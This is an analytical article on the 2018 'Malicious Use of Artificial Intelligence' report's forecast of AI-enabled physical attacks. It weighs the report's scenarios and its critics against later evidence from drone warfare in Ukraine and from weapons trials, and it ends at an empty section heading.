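# The 2018 "Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" report and its forecast of AI-enabled physical attacks

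## What the report predicted about physical attacks

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), by Brundage, Avin and colleagues, is a 100-page report on how people could use artificial intelligence (AI) to do deliberate harm. Its 26 authors divided the subject into three domains: digital security, which covers hacking and online fraud; political security, which covers surveillance and propaganda; and physical security, which covers attacks on people and infrastructure. The physical part is a forecast about drones, commercial robots and weapons that find their own targets, and about what attackers might do once they could combine cheap robots with advanced image-recognition software. When the report appeared, the Islamic State had only recently begun to attack from the air with cheap hobby drones. Over roughly the same years, the best image-recognition software had gone from labelling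 about 70% of test pictures correctly to 98%, above the human benchmark of 95%.

Brundage and colleagues used "AI" broadly, for digital systems that perform tasks people commonly think require intelligence. Machine learning is the part of the field in which a system improves at a task through experience. The report defined malicious use as any practice intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society. It used "drone" for any unmanned aerial robot, whether or not the robot makes decisions itself. Most drones in 2018 made few decisions because a person steered them remotely throughout the flight. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks a target without further human action after launch. A swarm is a group of robots that coordinate with one another, so drones that each have their own pilot or follow a fixed script are not a swarm. Non-state actors are terrorist groups,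 armed groups, criminal organisations and individuals who act without a government's authority.

### Authors and method

The report began with a workshop called "Bad Actor Risks in Artificial Intelligence", held in Oxford on 19 and 20 February 2017. Miles Brundage of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk chaired it. According to the Cambridge centre, they invited experts in cybersecurity, AI governance, AI safety, counter-terrorism and law enforcement. About three dozen people took part, including Ulrike Franke, who had written on drones as flying bombs, and Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, who was finishing a book on autonomous weapons.

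The first day opened with talks on cybersecurity, AI and robotics. Participants then split into groups to discuss threats and scenarios, and then possible defences. On the second day a smaller group agreed that the field needed a research agenda and voted on which countermeasures looked useful and tractable. Brundage, Avin and others wrote a draft and circulated it to everyone who had attended and to other specialists. OpenAI's *Preparing for malicious uses of AI* (2018) says the work took "almost a year". OpenAI, then a non-profit AI laboratory, supplied several of the authors. *How to Prepare for the Malicious Use of AI* (Cussins, 2018) counts 14 institutions in the final list. Cussins wrote it for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, which had part-funded the report.

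The report's predictions are informal expert judgement. The workshop vote concerned countermeasures, and the authors neither surveyed specialists on how likely the attacks were nor put a probability on any of them. The report states that many disagreements remained among its co-authors and that workshop participants did not necessarily endorse every finding. DW's *Researchers warn of malicious use of AI* (2018) quotes the researchers as saying, "Ultimately, we ended up with a lot more questions than answers." Without probabilities, nobody can score the forecast as they would a forecast of a 30% chance of rain. Readers can check only whether the events it described happened, when, and how closely they matched the description.

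### Scope and time horizon

Brundage and colleagues limited themselves to AI technology that existed in 2018, at least as a research demonstration, or that was plausible within the next five years. They considered only deliberate harm by someone who deploys an AI system or compromises someone else's. They left out accidents, indirect effects such as mass unemployment, and dangers that arise between parties with no malicious intent, such as a conflict that escalates uncontrollably because autonomous weapons act ever faster. War between states therefore matters to the forecast mainly as evidence of what the technology can do.

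The report warns that its scenarios are not "definitive forecasts". Some might not be technically possible within five years, others might be possible but never happen, and a few were already happening in limited form. This warning covers only the scenarios, and the authors write more firmly elsewhere. They "expect" attacks to become more effective and more finely targeted, and they say "we can expect" a growing gap between attack and defence in the near term. These are ordinary predictions, and the authors can fairly be held to them, though not to the details of an illustrative story.

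Some of the publicity for the report gave a longer time frame than the report itself. In the BBC's *AI ripe for exploitation, experts warn*, Avin said the report concentrated on AI that was available or likely within five years. In the same article a co-author, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, described what the world could look like "in the next five to 10 years". The University of Cambridge's launch announcement, *Global AI experts sound the alarm*, referred to "the coming decade". Five years from publication ended in February 2023 and ten years end in February 2028, so an attack in 2025 would fall within the forecast only under the longer time frame.

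### From six properties of AI to three changes in threats

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* predicted what attackers would be able and willing to do by reasoning from six properties of AI that bear on security, rather than by extrapolating from past attacks.

AI is dual-use, meaning people can use it for both good and harm. An autonomous drone needs much the same capabilities to deliver a parcel as to deliver explosives. AI systems are also commonly efficient and scalable. A system is efficient if, once trained, it does a task faster or more cheaply than a person could, and scalable if adding computing power or copies lets it do the task many more times. Face recognition is both, because one trained system can be run on many camera feeds for far less than the wages of human analysts. AI can also exceed human ability, as it already had in chess and Go, and "The Malicious Use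 of Artificial Intelligence" found no reason in principle why human performance should be the limit in most other tasks.

AI can also keep attackers anonymous and distance them psychologically from their victims. An assassin who uses an autonomous weapon instead of a handgun doesn't have to be at the scene or look at the victim. Advances in AI spread quickly because other researchers often reproduced a new algorithm within days or weeks and many published their code, though drones and powerful computers remained harder to obtain than software. An opponent can also exploit an AI system's weaknesses by corrupting the data it learns from, showing it an input designed to mislead it, or taking advantage of a flaw in the goal its designers gave it.

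Brundage and colleagues derived three changes from these properties. The first was that existing threats would expand. Efficiency and quick diffusion let more people carry out a given kind of attack, and scalability lets those who could already carry it out do so more often. As each attack takes fewer resources, attackers can justify targets that were not worth the trouble before. Distance also makes people more willing to attack. The report's evidence was that military drone operators, who still have to watch their targets and pull the trigger, frequently develop post-traumatic stress. Brundage and colleagues inferred that removing this burden could have a large effect on potential attackers. This inference is the most speculative step in the argument, because evidence that soldiers suffer after killing does not establish that dread of killing had been holding terrorists back.

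The report also predicted new kinds of attack. Attacks with large drone swarms would become possible only with software that can choose each drone's flight path, because no team of people could do so. Autonomous machines can also operate where no control signal reaches them, such as under water or near a jammer. Attackers could also exploit the weaknesses of AI to make other people's machines fail. For example, an altered stop sign might cause a driverless car to crash. If many robots run the same software, one trick could defeat all of them at once. In the report's worst case, an attack on a server that directs autonomous weapons might cause them to fire on their own side or on civilians.

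Lastly, the report predicted that the typical character of attacks would change. It reasoned from phishing, the use of fraudulent messages to obtain money or passwords. A phisher can send many generic messages or a few carefully tailored ones, and AI makes it less work to send many tailored ones. By the same reasoning, physical attacks would likely become more effective, larger and more selective at the same time. They would also likely be harder to trace, because attackers could remain anonymous, and more of them would likely exploit flaws in AI systems as the use of AI spread.

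The reasoning applies better to software than to machines, because copying a program costs almost nothing, while every additional drone has to be bought, armed and brought within range. "Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" partly allowed for this by distinguishing hardware costs from software costs and noting that much of robotics had changed far less dramatically over the previous decade than other parts of AI.

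### The SweepBot scenario

Brundage and colleagues illustrated the physical domain with a short fictional interim report by investigators into an attack on 3 June at the German finance ministry. Late one night, a "SweepBot" office-cleaning robot, the same brand the ministry uses, enters the underground car park. It waits for two of the ministry's robots to come through on their usual round, follows them into a service lift and parks beside the others in a utility room. On the day of the attack, it works among them, picking up litter, sweeping corridors and maintaining windows. When it visually detects the finance minister, Dr Brenda Gusmile, it stops cleaning and heads straight for her. A bomb hidden inside the robot explodes, killing the minister and wounding staff nearby.

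The investigators have the camera footage, and with the manufacturer's help they trace the robot to an office-supply shop in Potsdam, where the buyer paid cash. Shops in the Berlin area sell several hundred of these robots every week, and the investigators have no further leads.

Of the six properties, the story most clearly illustrates dual use, because the weapon is a cleaning robot that spends most of the story cleaning. It also illustrates distance, since whoever planned the killing is absent when it happens. Rapid diffusion is in the background, as an ordinary shop sells a machine that can find its way around a building and pick out one person. The story has little to do with scale or superhuman abilities, because it involves one robot and one intended victim. Nor does anyone trick an AI system in the technical sense. The robot gets in because nobody at the ministry questions a machine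 that looks as if it belongs there, and the authors mentioned some evidence that people trust mobile robots too readily.

Investigators fail to find the culprit for two reasons, only one of which involves AI. Security cameras would have recorded a human assassin's face, but the robot can be traced only to the shop that sold it. The buyer paid cash, which would also have hidden the buyer of a kitchen knife. Cussins therefore took the story as a reason to consider registration requirements for robots.

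Retellings of the cleaning-robot scenario changed small details that affect its meaning. OpenAI summarised it as malicious actors "hacking a cleaning robot", whereas in the original the intruder is a robot that somebody bought. A manufacturer might prevent hacking with better software, but that would not stop a customer with bad intentions. The AFP news agency's account, published in BusinessWorld as *Security experts raise the alarm over ‘malicious use’ of AI tech*, gave the robot "hidden facial recognition software". The original mentions only "visual detection" and does not say how the robot recognises the minister.

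### Seven claims about physical attacks

The scenarios and the chapter on physical security contain, between them, seven claims that later events can bear out or contradict.

(a) Attackers turn commercial robots and drones into weapons. They might buy or hijack drones or driverless vehicles and use them to deliver explosives or cause crashes. The report cited the size of the market: companies sold about 41,000 service robots for professional use and 5.4 million for homes in 2015, and the US aviation regulator registered more than 670,000 drones in 2016 and 2017. Many of these machines can be adapted to almost any purpose. This was already happening with remotely piloted drones in 2018, as the report acknowledged, citing the Islamic State and Hamas. The claim is therefore a prediction only if it means that the practice will spread to other groups and other kinds of machine, or that AI will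 come to play a part in it.

(b) Automation would replace attackers' skill. The report gave the example of a long-range rifle that aims itself. It also noted that drones had been unstable and hard to fly a decade earlier but had since gained automatic stabilization. On a generous reading, any attacker's use of an easy-to-fly drone supports the prediction. A stricter reading would require untrained people to carry out attacks that had previously taken an expert.

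(c) Autonomy could let one person do more damage by launching many armed drones at once. If every drone needs a pilot, the number of pilots limits the size of the attack, and autonomy removes that limit. An attack in which drones clearly outnumber the people controlling them would be evidence for this prediction.

Brundage and colleagues described swarms that coordinate themselves, with networks of robots "cooperating at machine speed" to monitor large areas and carry out rapid, coordinated attacks. Their summary mentioned a swarm of thousands of micro-drones. Drones that arrive together are not necessarily a swarm of this kind, because each may have its own pilot and the pilots may have agreed on a time.

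(e) The report predicted that attacks would happen far from the attacker, without a radio link, and would be hard to attribute. Only countries able to afford weapons such as cruise missiles had been able to carry out precise long-range strikes, and cheap robots would give others that ability. An attack may have only some of these features. A remotely piloted drone lets its pilot stay far away, but a defender can jam its link. A drone that needs no link may still be easy to attribute if the group that sent it boasts of the attack.

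(f) Drones use face recognition to kill chosen people in a crowd. This is the most specific of the claims and became the most prominent. Avin described to the BBC a malicious individual buying a single drone and training it to find a particular person, and the University of Cambridge described commercial drones as "face-targeting missiles". The report is more tentative. It mentions a swarm of face-recognising drones in half a sentence, as something that "might be" an example of the trend towards finer targeting.

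*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* was firmest in predicting that physical attacks would outpace defences in the near term. Physical defences need a lot of capital, while the hardware and software for an attack were becoming more widespread. Online, a company such as Google can filter malicious messages for all its users at once. Nobody holds a comparable position in the physical world, where an attack can happen anywhere and many people live in places that cannot pay for large-scale protection. A central difficulty is the cost-exchange ratio, which is what the defender spends to stop a weapon divided by what the attacker spent on it. If a defender spends $10,000 to bring down a $500 drone, the ratio is 20. The report expected airports and military bases to have some protection and crowded public places to have very little. It predicted an "extended risk period", but also listed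 points of control, such as manufacturers and shops, where a measure could make an attack harder.

The report makes some of these claims more firmly than others. It directly predicts the gap between attack and defence and gives reasons for it. Skill replacement, one-person mass attacks and self-coordinating swarms come from its list of scenarios, which it warns are not definitive forecasts, although its general argument about efficiency and scale also supports them.

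### What the authors conceded

Brundage and colleagues wrote that the threat from armed robots "exists independently of AI". People were steering most robots in 2018, and piloted drones and ground robots were already playing a major role in some conflicts. Falling hardware prices were also driving the threat. They thought AI could magnify it by making the machines autonomous. A rising count of drone attacks is therefore weak evidence for the forecast about AI. It supports the claim that attackers would use commercial machines, and perhaps the claim that defenders would struggle, but an attack can't be counted as evidence for the rest of the forecast without knowing what the software did.

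The report also considered the most massive harms the least likely. Governments and large corporations have the most to lose and can pay for protection, so they would probably adopt new defences first. An attack on a facility that holds weapons of mass destruction, for example, would face the best of those defences, though the level of risk would depend on how fast attack and defence each develop. Small businesses, poorer states and private individuals would have to wait until protection became cheap or was built into ordinary products. Some of the most worrying attackers, according to the report, would be small groups and individuals with highly unusual aims, whom the authorities find hard to anticipate, as with mass shootings. The report warned that without a serious effort to trace and punish attackers, there could be "an ongoing state of low- to medium-level attacks" and a slow loss of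 trust within societies and between governments.

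## Arguments for and against the forecast

Critics began objecting to *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* within days of its publication. They mostly questioned whether attackers would bother with the technology, how likely the attacks were, and what societies might give up to prevent them.

### The cleaning robot and low-tech terrorism

The British writer Kenan Malik (2018), in *The Need for an Intelligent Debate About Artificial Intelligence*, responded to the report in the Observer on 25 February. The headline presented "techno panic" as a greater danger than robots, but his column is kinder to the report than that suggests. He thought nobody could rationally debate Stephen Hawking's and Elon Musk's warnings about the end of humanity, but he credited the report with looking at technology that existed or soon would. He expected AI to bring sharper forms of familiar problems.

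Malik opened with the SweepBot story. He argued that the robot could have reached the minister only if the authorities had failed to check a government building for explosives, and that a human bomber could have exploited the same failure. He wrote that "the problem exposed is not technology but security." Like the AFP news agency, he mistakenly described the robot as having "facial recognition", but the error does not affect his argument about how a bomb got into the building.

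The best reply to Malik is that someone who attacks with a robot need not be willing to die or be caught, as a human bomber must, so more people might attempt the attack even if security stayed the same. Malik did not address this point, which follows from what Brundage and colleagues wrote about anonymity and distance. However, their discussion of countermeasures partly supports him. They noted that an attacker needs a dangerous payload as well as a drone, and that developed countries have long had reasonably effective controls on explosive materials. Security services also foil many plots, some of them while the plotters are still trying to obtain what they need. A more capable robot does not make it easier to get explosives or to avoid being stopped by the security services.

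Malik also argued that for two decades the authorities had panicked about terrorists acquiring "dirty bombs" and other advanced weapons, while terrorists increasingly turned to simple methods such as driving cars into crowds. Peter Bergen, in a September 2026 article for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, gives figures that support this. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with trained scientists and hundreds of millions of dollars, killed 13 people when it released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. One man with semi-automatic weapons killed 49 in an Orlando nightclub in 2016, and one man with a truck killed 14 in New Orleans on New Year's Day 2025.

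Attackers have already put one mass-produced machine, the car, to a new use, which is what the report predicted for drones. Paul Scharre, who co-wrote the report, had made this comparison two months earlier in a passage quoted in Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018). He wrote that the technology for turning hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons was "already too ubiquitous to stop", much as nobody can keep cars away from terrorists. Nerve gas is hard to make and isn't sold in shops, so its history may be a poor guide to drones. Brundage and colleagues argued more generally that criminals and terrorists use electricity, software and computer networks like everyone else, because at some point using a general-purpose technology becomes easier than avoiding it. An article in War on the Rocks, a national-security publication, went further, warning that drone expertise combined with better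 AI could let terrorist groups acquire or develop "killer robots".

None of these replies establishes when the forecast attacks would occur. An attack with a car takes almost no preparation, and if Malik is right about terrorists' habits, they will wait until an attack with an autonomous drone takes almost none either. This is a serious problem for a five-year forecast, but a much smaller one for the general claim that attackers eventually adopt whatever everyone else uses.

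### Scenarios without probabilities

*What's missing from the Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence report?*, a blog post of 21 February 2018, objected that the report had no concept of risk. Security professionals calculate risk as probability multiplied by impact. By that measure, a 1-in-1,000 chance of an attack that would kill 1,000 people is as great a risk as an attack certain to kill one person. The report repeatedly described threats as "plausible" but barely defined the word, so readers could not tell which scenarios deserved attention first. The post also remarked that three of the four recommendations would give AI-related research more priority and perhaps more money, which it called "a standard tactic for academics".

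Brundage and colleagues considered any confident long-term prediction impossible because so much depended on technical progress, attackers' strategies and defenders' choices, but they argued that uncertainty "should not paralyse us from taking precautionary action today". Attacks that nobody has yet carried out also have no past frequency from which to calculate a probability.

This argument is a good defence of cheap precautions, such as having a company's own staff try to break into its systems before outsiders do. It is less convincing for expensive ones. A city that can afford only one of car barriers and anti-drone equipment needs a rough idea of which attack is more likely. Participants in the Oxford workshop voted on countermeasures and could have voted on likelihoods too, even if they could only give wide ranges.

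### State violence and restrictions on research

Malik remarked in passing that the drones killing people in 2018 did so mainly in the name of the "war on terror", which means governments were flying them. The report's physical chapter is mostly about terrorists, criminals and lone attackers. Its political chapter covers state surveillance, but a note there sets aside what it calls much larger issues, including corporate and state control of AI and the concentration of data. Yannick Veilleux-Lepage made a related criticism of terrorism research as a whole in April 2026, arguing that it had concentrated on misuse of AI and neglected AI's structural relationship with political violence, according to Small Wars Journal's *Artificial Intelligence and the Structural Drivers of Political Violence* (2026).

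The report openly excludes system-level threats, which it calls "real, important, and urgent". This omission does not make its forecast false, but it can mislead readers about who is most likely to use these weapons. One useful passage on that point predicts that governments will weaponise whichever kinds of attack prove hardest to defend against, and that the capability will then probably spread widely.

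Malik's last worry was that people would come to accept more surveillance in exchange for safety, or agree to restrict some AI findings to "a select few individuals and institutions". The second fear overstates what Brundage and colleagues proposed. They put their ideas about openness as questions, such as whether researchers should assess the risks of some results before publishing them, or share certain findings only with trusted organisations. They also stressed the benefits of open research and warned companies against using misuse as an excuse for secrecy. Still, Malik's fear had some basis, because they wrote that people "can and should" act on their recommendations at once, including by experimenting with new models of openness where appropriate. The blog post praised the same passage and described it as significant that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which normally favours openness,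 had put its name to it.

This dispute matters less for physical attacks than it seems, because Brundage and colleagues observed that much of the relevant software was already public and doubted that limiting the spread of code could fully succeed. Malik's concern about surveillance is harder to answer. Brundage and colleagues expected police and intelligence services to use AI to catch more plotters, but conceded that such advances would do nothing to prevent abuses by authoritarian governments.

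### The dispute over "Slaughterbots"

A more technical argument had begun three months before the report came out, with the short film "Slaughterbots", released in November 2017 to coincide with United Nations meetings on autonomous weapons. In the film, armed forces build tiny autonomous drones that each seek out and kill one person. Terrorists soon obtain them, and mass killings follow around the world. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who campaigns for a ban on such weapons, told Crowder (2017) that he wrote a one-page outline but that little of it survived. The Future of Life Institute, which also helped fund the report, paid for the film.

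Scharre had led the Pentagon working group that drafted US policy on autonomy in weapons. In *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), he called the film effective propaganda but a miserable failure as an argument for a ban. He accepted that the technology was feasible, but said the plot depended on four further assumptions, which he judged "questionable, at best, to completely fanciful". Russell, Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark published a point-by-point reply in January 2018, and Scharre answered them on 2 February.

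The film assumes that governments will mass-produce lethal micro-drones as weapons of mass destruction. Russell's case depends heavily on this assumption because he is worried about the number of drones. He was "not too worried" about swarms of robotic tanks, according to Breaking Defense's *Genocide Swarms & Assassin Drones* (2019). A small drone that can recognize someone's face is frightening, but thousands or millions of them could change the strategic balance. It is hard to see how a terrorist group could obtain that many without a state's factories, but most of what the report predicted does not require such numbers.

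Scharre was most scornful of the assumption that no defence exists, which he called a "farce". He said the US government was already working on many ways to stop small drones, and suggested that chicken wire would defeat the ones in the film. Yet the report he co-authored, published two months later, describes defences against robots as "incomplete and expensive" and predicts that attackers will have the advantage outside heavily guarded sites. The two judgements are compatible, because chicken wire protects only what is behind it and most people spend their days in places without such screens. The existence of a countermeasure doesn't settle who will have protection or how much it will cost, which is what the report's claim is about.

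The film's scenario also depends on governments being unable to keep military-grade weapons from terrorists. Scharre thought governments could do this, but he wrote that nothing would keep the underlying technology from terrorists, who might use it to build crude weapons. The treaty ban Russell wanted might stop states from manufacturing micro-drones by the million, but it would do little about converted hobby drones. The report likewise said that arms control was unlikely to stop determined non-state actors.

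The remaining assumption is that terrorists can launch large coordinated attacks. Scharre's position on this looks more moderate in his rejoinder, *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (2018), than in his original essay. He pointed to two recent attacks by non-state groups, one with 13 homemade drones on a Russian air base in Syria and one with three remote-controlled boats on an oil tanker in the Red Sea. He predicted more such attacks, with greater scale and autonomy, and "eventually" with drones that cooperate as a swarm. He did not expect non-state groups to reach a scale that would justify calling drones weapons of mass destruction.

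That is close to what the report forecast, without its most extreme possibilities. Scharre concluded that he and his opponents agreed about what was technically feasible, and that they differed as much over politics and how institutions react as over engineering. If he is right, the argument depends on whether governments build these weapons in bulk, how well they guard them, and how capable terrorist groups prove to be, so a successful test flight cannot settle it.

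### Expert judgement since 2018

In 2020 four researchers at University College London, Caldwell, Andrews, Tanay and Griffin, published a more structured exercise, *AI-enabled future crime*. They drew on research, news and fiction to list 20 crimes that AI might make possible over the next 15 years. Over two days, 31 people from universities, companies, police forces, government and security agencies compared the crimes by how much harm they would do, how much the criminal would gain, how easy they would be to carry out and how hard they would be to stop. Faked audio and video ranked as the most worrying. Concern about physical attacks varied. Driverless vehicles used as weapons were also in the group of highest concern, autonomous attack drones were in the middle group, and small burglar robots were near the bottom because householders could easily keep them out. The ranking is only relative,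 so it does not show how often drone attacks will happen.

By 2026 specialists were divided, partly because they were answering different questions. Andrew Glazzard, David McIlhatton and Paul Martin, writing in CTC Sentinel (2026), found limited evidence that generative AI, which produces text and images, fundamentally alters terrorism, but thought it could make propaganda, recruitment, reconnaissance and planning more efficient. Daniel Byman and Subrahmanian (2026) reached a similar view in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. They expected AI to lower barriers to propaganda, recruitment, disinformation and planning, but not to transform terrorism quickly.

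The CSIS reasoning resembles Malik's. According to HSToday's *Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Terrorism by Expanding Existing Threats*, Byman and Subrahmanian argued that terrorist groups are short of resources and prefer guns, homemade bombs and vehicles because these are cheap and dependable. They also gave counterexamples, such as Hezbollah's use of drones and precision-guided weapons. They warned that focusing on highly sophisticated attacks could obscure the more ordinary ways AI helps groups survive.

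Other specialists were more alarmed, at least about drones. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Twenty-Five Years After 9/11, the United States Is Unprepared* (2026), Bruce Hoffman and Farah Pandith called drones the most pressing threat from terrorists and other hostile actors, and arguably the most pressing of the past quarter century. They cited more than 400 illegal drone flights over US airports in the first quarter of 2025, and 350 incursions at over a hundred military bases. These figures show that US airspace is porous, but not how many of the pilots meant harm or whether any of the drones used AI. In the Washington Institute's *Twenty-Five Years After Sept. 11, We’re Losing Sight of the Threat* (2026), Michael Jacobson and Scott Allan thought the country much safer from another catastrophic attack but singled out drones as "a particular peril". Analysts in Ruberry's *Experts warn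 of new terrorism threats from AI, drones* (Semafor, 2026) said the jihadi movement was too fractured to repeat an operation as sophisticated as the September 11 attacks, but that advanced technologies posed equally dangerous terrorist threats.

Hoffman and Pandith's view of drones is compatible with Byman and Subrahmanian's view of AI. Brundage and colleagues had already acknowledged that armed robots were a threat even without AI.

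Experts can identify what an attack would require and where it is likely to fail, as the point about explosives illustrates. They have been much worse at judging which unfamiliar attack will come next. Bergen describes how senior US officials discounted al-Qaeda before September 2001 because they were preoccupied with hostile states, then overestimated the danger of terrorists with weapons of mass destruction so much that it helped lead them into war in Iraq. Bergen nevertheless took the rise of AI seriously, and quoted the economist Thomas Schelling's warning not to "confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable". Lawson (2026) drew the opposite lesson in *The 9/11 Lesson for AI?*, arguing that officials in the 1990s had imagined so many exotic technological threats that they did not know which to focus on.

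Evidence from attackers is rarer but more valuable. Bergen cites a July 2026 study by Antonia Juelich of Cambridge University, who interviewed 27 former members of the Nigerian group Boko Haram. She found that the group had used AI to plan attacks and design explosives, and that Islamic State members had come in person to train them.

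## What trials and warfare show the technology can do

Boko Haram reportedly used AI for planning and design, which requires little more than a computer. The physical attacks in the 2018 forecast require machines that can move through the real world and recognise what is around them. Nearly all the public evidence on how well machines do this comes from armies and arms companies.

Journalists and manufacturers use "AI drone" for piloted drones, autonomous weapons and swarms. They also use it for partly autonomous drones, where a person picks the target and software steers the last stretch of the flight, often because jamming has cut the radio link. A swarm is not necessarily an autonomous weapon, because a person may still choose its targets.

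### Piloted drones and automatic guidance

People pilot most of the drones in the war in Ukraine. In 2024 Ukraine built nearly 2 million drones and began buying 10,000 with AI features, about 0.5% of the total, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. In December 2024 Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi without infantry, using dozens of ground robots and drones that people steered remotely.

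The CSIS study, based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and US manufacturers, reports that automatic guidance raised the share of drones reaching their targets from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. Units could often use one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. These figures are estimates from people who use or sell the equipment, not from a controlled trial, and a "hit" could mean landing within a reasonable distance of the target. The improvement is still plausible, because a drone that steers itself at the end of its flight no longer depends on a clear radio signal or an operator's steady hand. Charles Forrester, a defence analyst interviewed by Muir (2026) in *Forget the Terminator*, described Russian drones on which AI takes over when jamming cuts off the operator.

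The same study supports the prediction that automation would replace attackers' skill. Soldiers could learn to use drones with autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day, where they had once needed extensive flying practice. Skill still matters a great deal with piloted drones, however. Ukrainian drone teams with years of war experience played the enemy in a Swedish exercise in spring 2026 and "destroyed" the Swedish forces, according to Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Drone Operators ‘Defeat’ Swedish Forces During Training* (2026).

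Ukraine's attack on Russian airfields on 1 June 2025 looked more like the mass attack that Brundage and colleagues described. President Volodymyr Zelensky said that Ukraine had used 117 drones. Ukraine's security service said it had combined manual control with AI, and that some drones that lost their signal continued by themselves along planned routes. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, while US officials estimated that up to 20 were hit and about 10 destroyed. The attack showed that cheap drones can do heavy damage far behind the front. It is poor evidence that autonomy lets one person do the work of many, because by Zelensky's account Ukraine had roughly one operator for every drone.

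### Drones that choose their own targets

Weapons that find their own targets existed before the 2018 forecast. Israel's Harpy, in service since the 1990s, can find and attack radar transmitters whose positions were unknown at launch, using the signals they emit. Recognising a soldier or a lorry by sight is harder for software, because the background changes and the target may be camouflaged.

The first widely reported case of an autonomous weapon attacking people is doubtful. In March 2021, a United Nations panel of experts described drones pursuing retreating forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar in Libya a year earlier. The panel wrote that the weapons included a Turkish-made drone programmed to attack without a data link to its operator. Many news outlets took this as the first killing by an autonomous weapon, but the panel did not state that the drone was operating autonomously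 during the attack or that it had killed anyone. The panel also described the forces as "remotely engaged", which suggests a pilot. The manufacturer's chief executive said the drone could not attack a person unless an operator pressed a button.

The testimony for a Ukrainian case is firmer, though it comes from a single source. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who owns a Ukrainian drone company, told New Scientist in June 2026 that his aircraft had killed Russian soldiers without human direction in a 2024 trial. According to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), ten drones flew towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they found, and two soldiers reportedly died. AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* reports that the operators had no video feed or other link to the drones and that his company has not repeated the trial. Ukraine's rules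 forbid using drones this way. A later Small Wars Journal article treated the deaths as unconfirmed but argued that armies may start adapting to a claim like this long before anyone establishes whether it is true.

The best-documented case is a Russian attack on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, which The New York Times reported on 24 August. A drone exploded near a petrol station and killed a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. According to a summary of the article by the news site Meduza (2026), Ukrainian officials and forensic investigators found that the drones in the attack could not communicate with an operator. The one that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. Investigators who read the drone's software said they could tell what kinds of target it had been trained to attack. Experts believe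 these were the first deaths inflicted by Russia without a human in the loop (Ruberry, *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, 2026).

Russian operators still chose the petrol station. Investigators believe the software was meant to pick the exact object to hit on arrival, such as a gas tank. But the drone failed to get round a building and exploded before reaching its target, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). Neither the operators nor the software seems to have selected the three people who died. The case shows that an army has sent autonomous drones into a city and that people can die when one fails, but not that the drones choose targets well.

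Most of this evidence comes from Ukrainian officials, who have an interest in how the world sees Russian weapons. They showed reporters the wreckage of two similar drones, and the reporters photographed the computers inside, but the article did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians. Ukrainian investigators had found similar wreckage before July, and Ukraine said Russia had been testing such drones in Zaporizhzhia since May. Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said Ukraine has been running its own tests in occupied Crimea. No deaths have been reported from those tests.

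Some of the clearest evidence on target choice comes from a test range in Sweden. In January 2026 a small drone flew over snow-covered ground, detected several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and struck it. InternetUA's *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі штучним інтелектом сам обрав ціль* (2026), a Ukrainian-language account, reports that a standby pilot never had to step in. But people had defined the mission, launched the drone and drawn the map it relied on, as Amir noted in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (2026). Choosing the most valuable vehicle on a prepared range is also far easier than telling a soldier from a farmer in a village, and one success is little evidence of how often the system would fail. BAE Systems Bofors, the arms company that hosted the demonstration, did not mention the strike in its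 press release.

A specialist interviewed by GZERO Media described cases in Ukraine in which recognition software had labelled a Ukrainian soldier as Russian. Nobody died, because a person still had to confirm the target. The Ukrainians concluded that they could not leave that decision to a machine.

### Swarms

Ukrainian units have used drone swarms, but only small ones. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that one unit had used swarm software more than 100 times, usually with one reconnaissance drone and two small bombers, and never with more than eight drones. A person set the target, and the software determined when each drone would strike and which would go first. An officer said that three people could run a mission that would otherwise have needed nine. The developer had tested the software with up to 25 drones. The six silent drones over Zaporizhzhia had no radio contact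 with one another, which suggests they were not a swarm.

On 13 January 2026, one operator at a US military range in Florida directed three armed drones that hit three separate targets at the same time, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Auterion Demonstrates One-Operator Drone Swarm Strike in U.S. Live-Fire Test* (2026). The account came from Auterion, which supplied the drones' software and called the test a world first. Auterion executive Lorenz Meier told Resilience Media that the company had also demonstrated swarms of 22 drones with the US Marine Corps.

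Announced capabilities tend to exceed demonstrated ones. In January 2025 the Swedish defence minister, Pål Jonson, described a system with which one soldier could control up to 100 small drones (Jennings, *Sweden to field fast-tracked 'swarming drone' capability, says defence minister*). The demonstration video showed ten drones taking off and sending back pictures (Gosselin-Malo, 2025, *Sweden unveils drone swarm to be paired with ground troops*). Some light shows use thousands of drones, but those drones follow a fixed script, so the shows are not evidence of larger swarms.

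These results support the prediction that autonomy would let fewer people control more drones. In Ukraine it cut the number of people needed by a factor of three, and in Florida one person did a job that would have taken three pilots. Both cases involved far fewer drones than the thousands of micro-drones that Brundage and colleagues mentioned in their summary, or the numbers that worried Stuart Russell in the dispute over "Slaughterbots". Larger swarms may well follow, but coordination gets harder as the group grows, particularly if an enemy is jamming the signals the drones use to communicate.

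### Commercial robots

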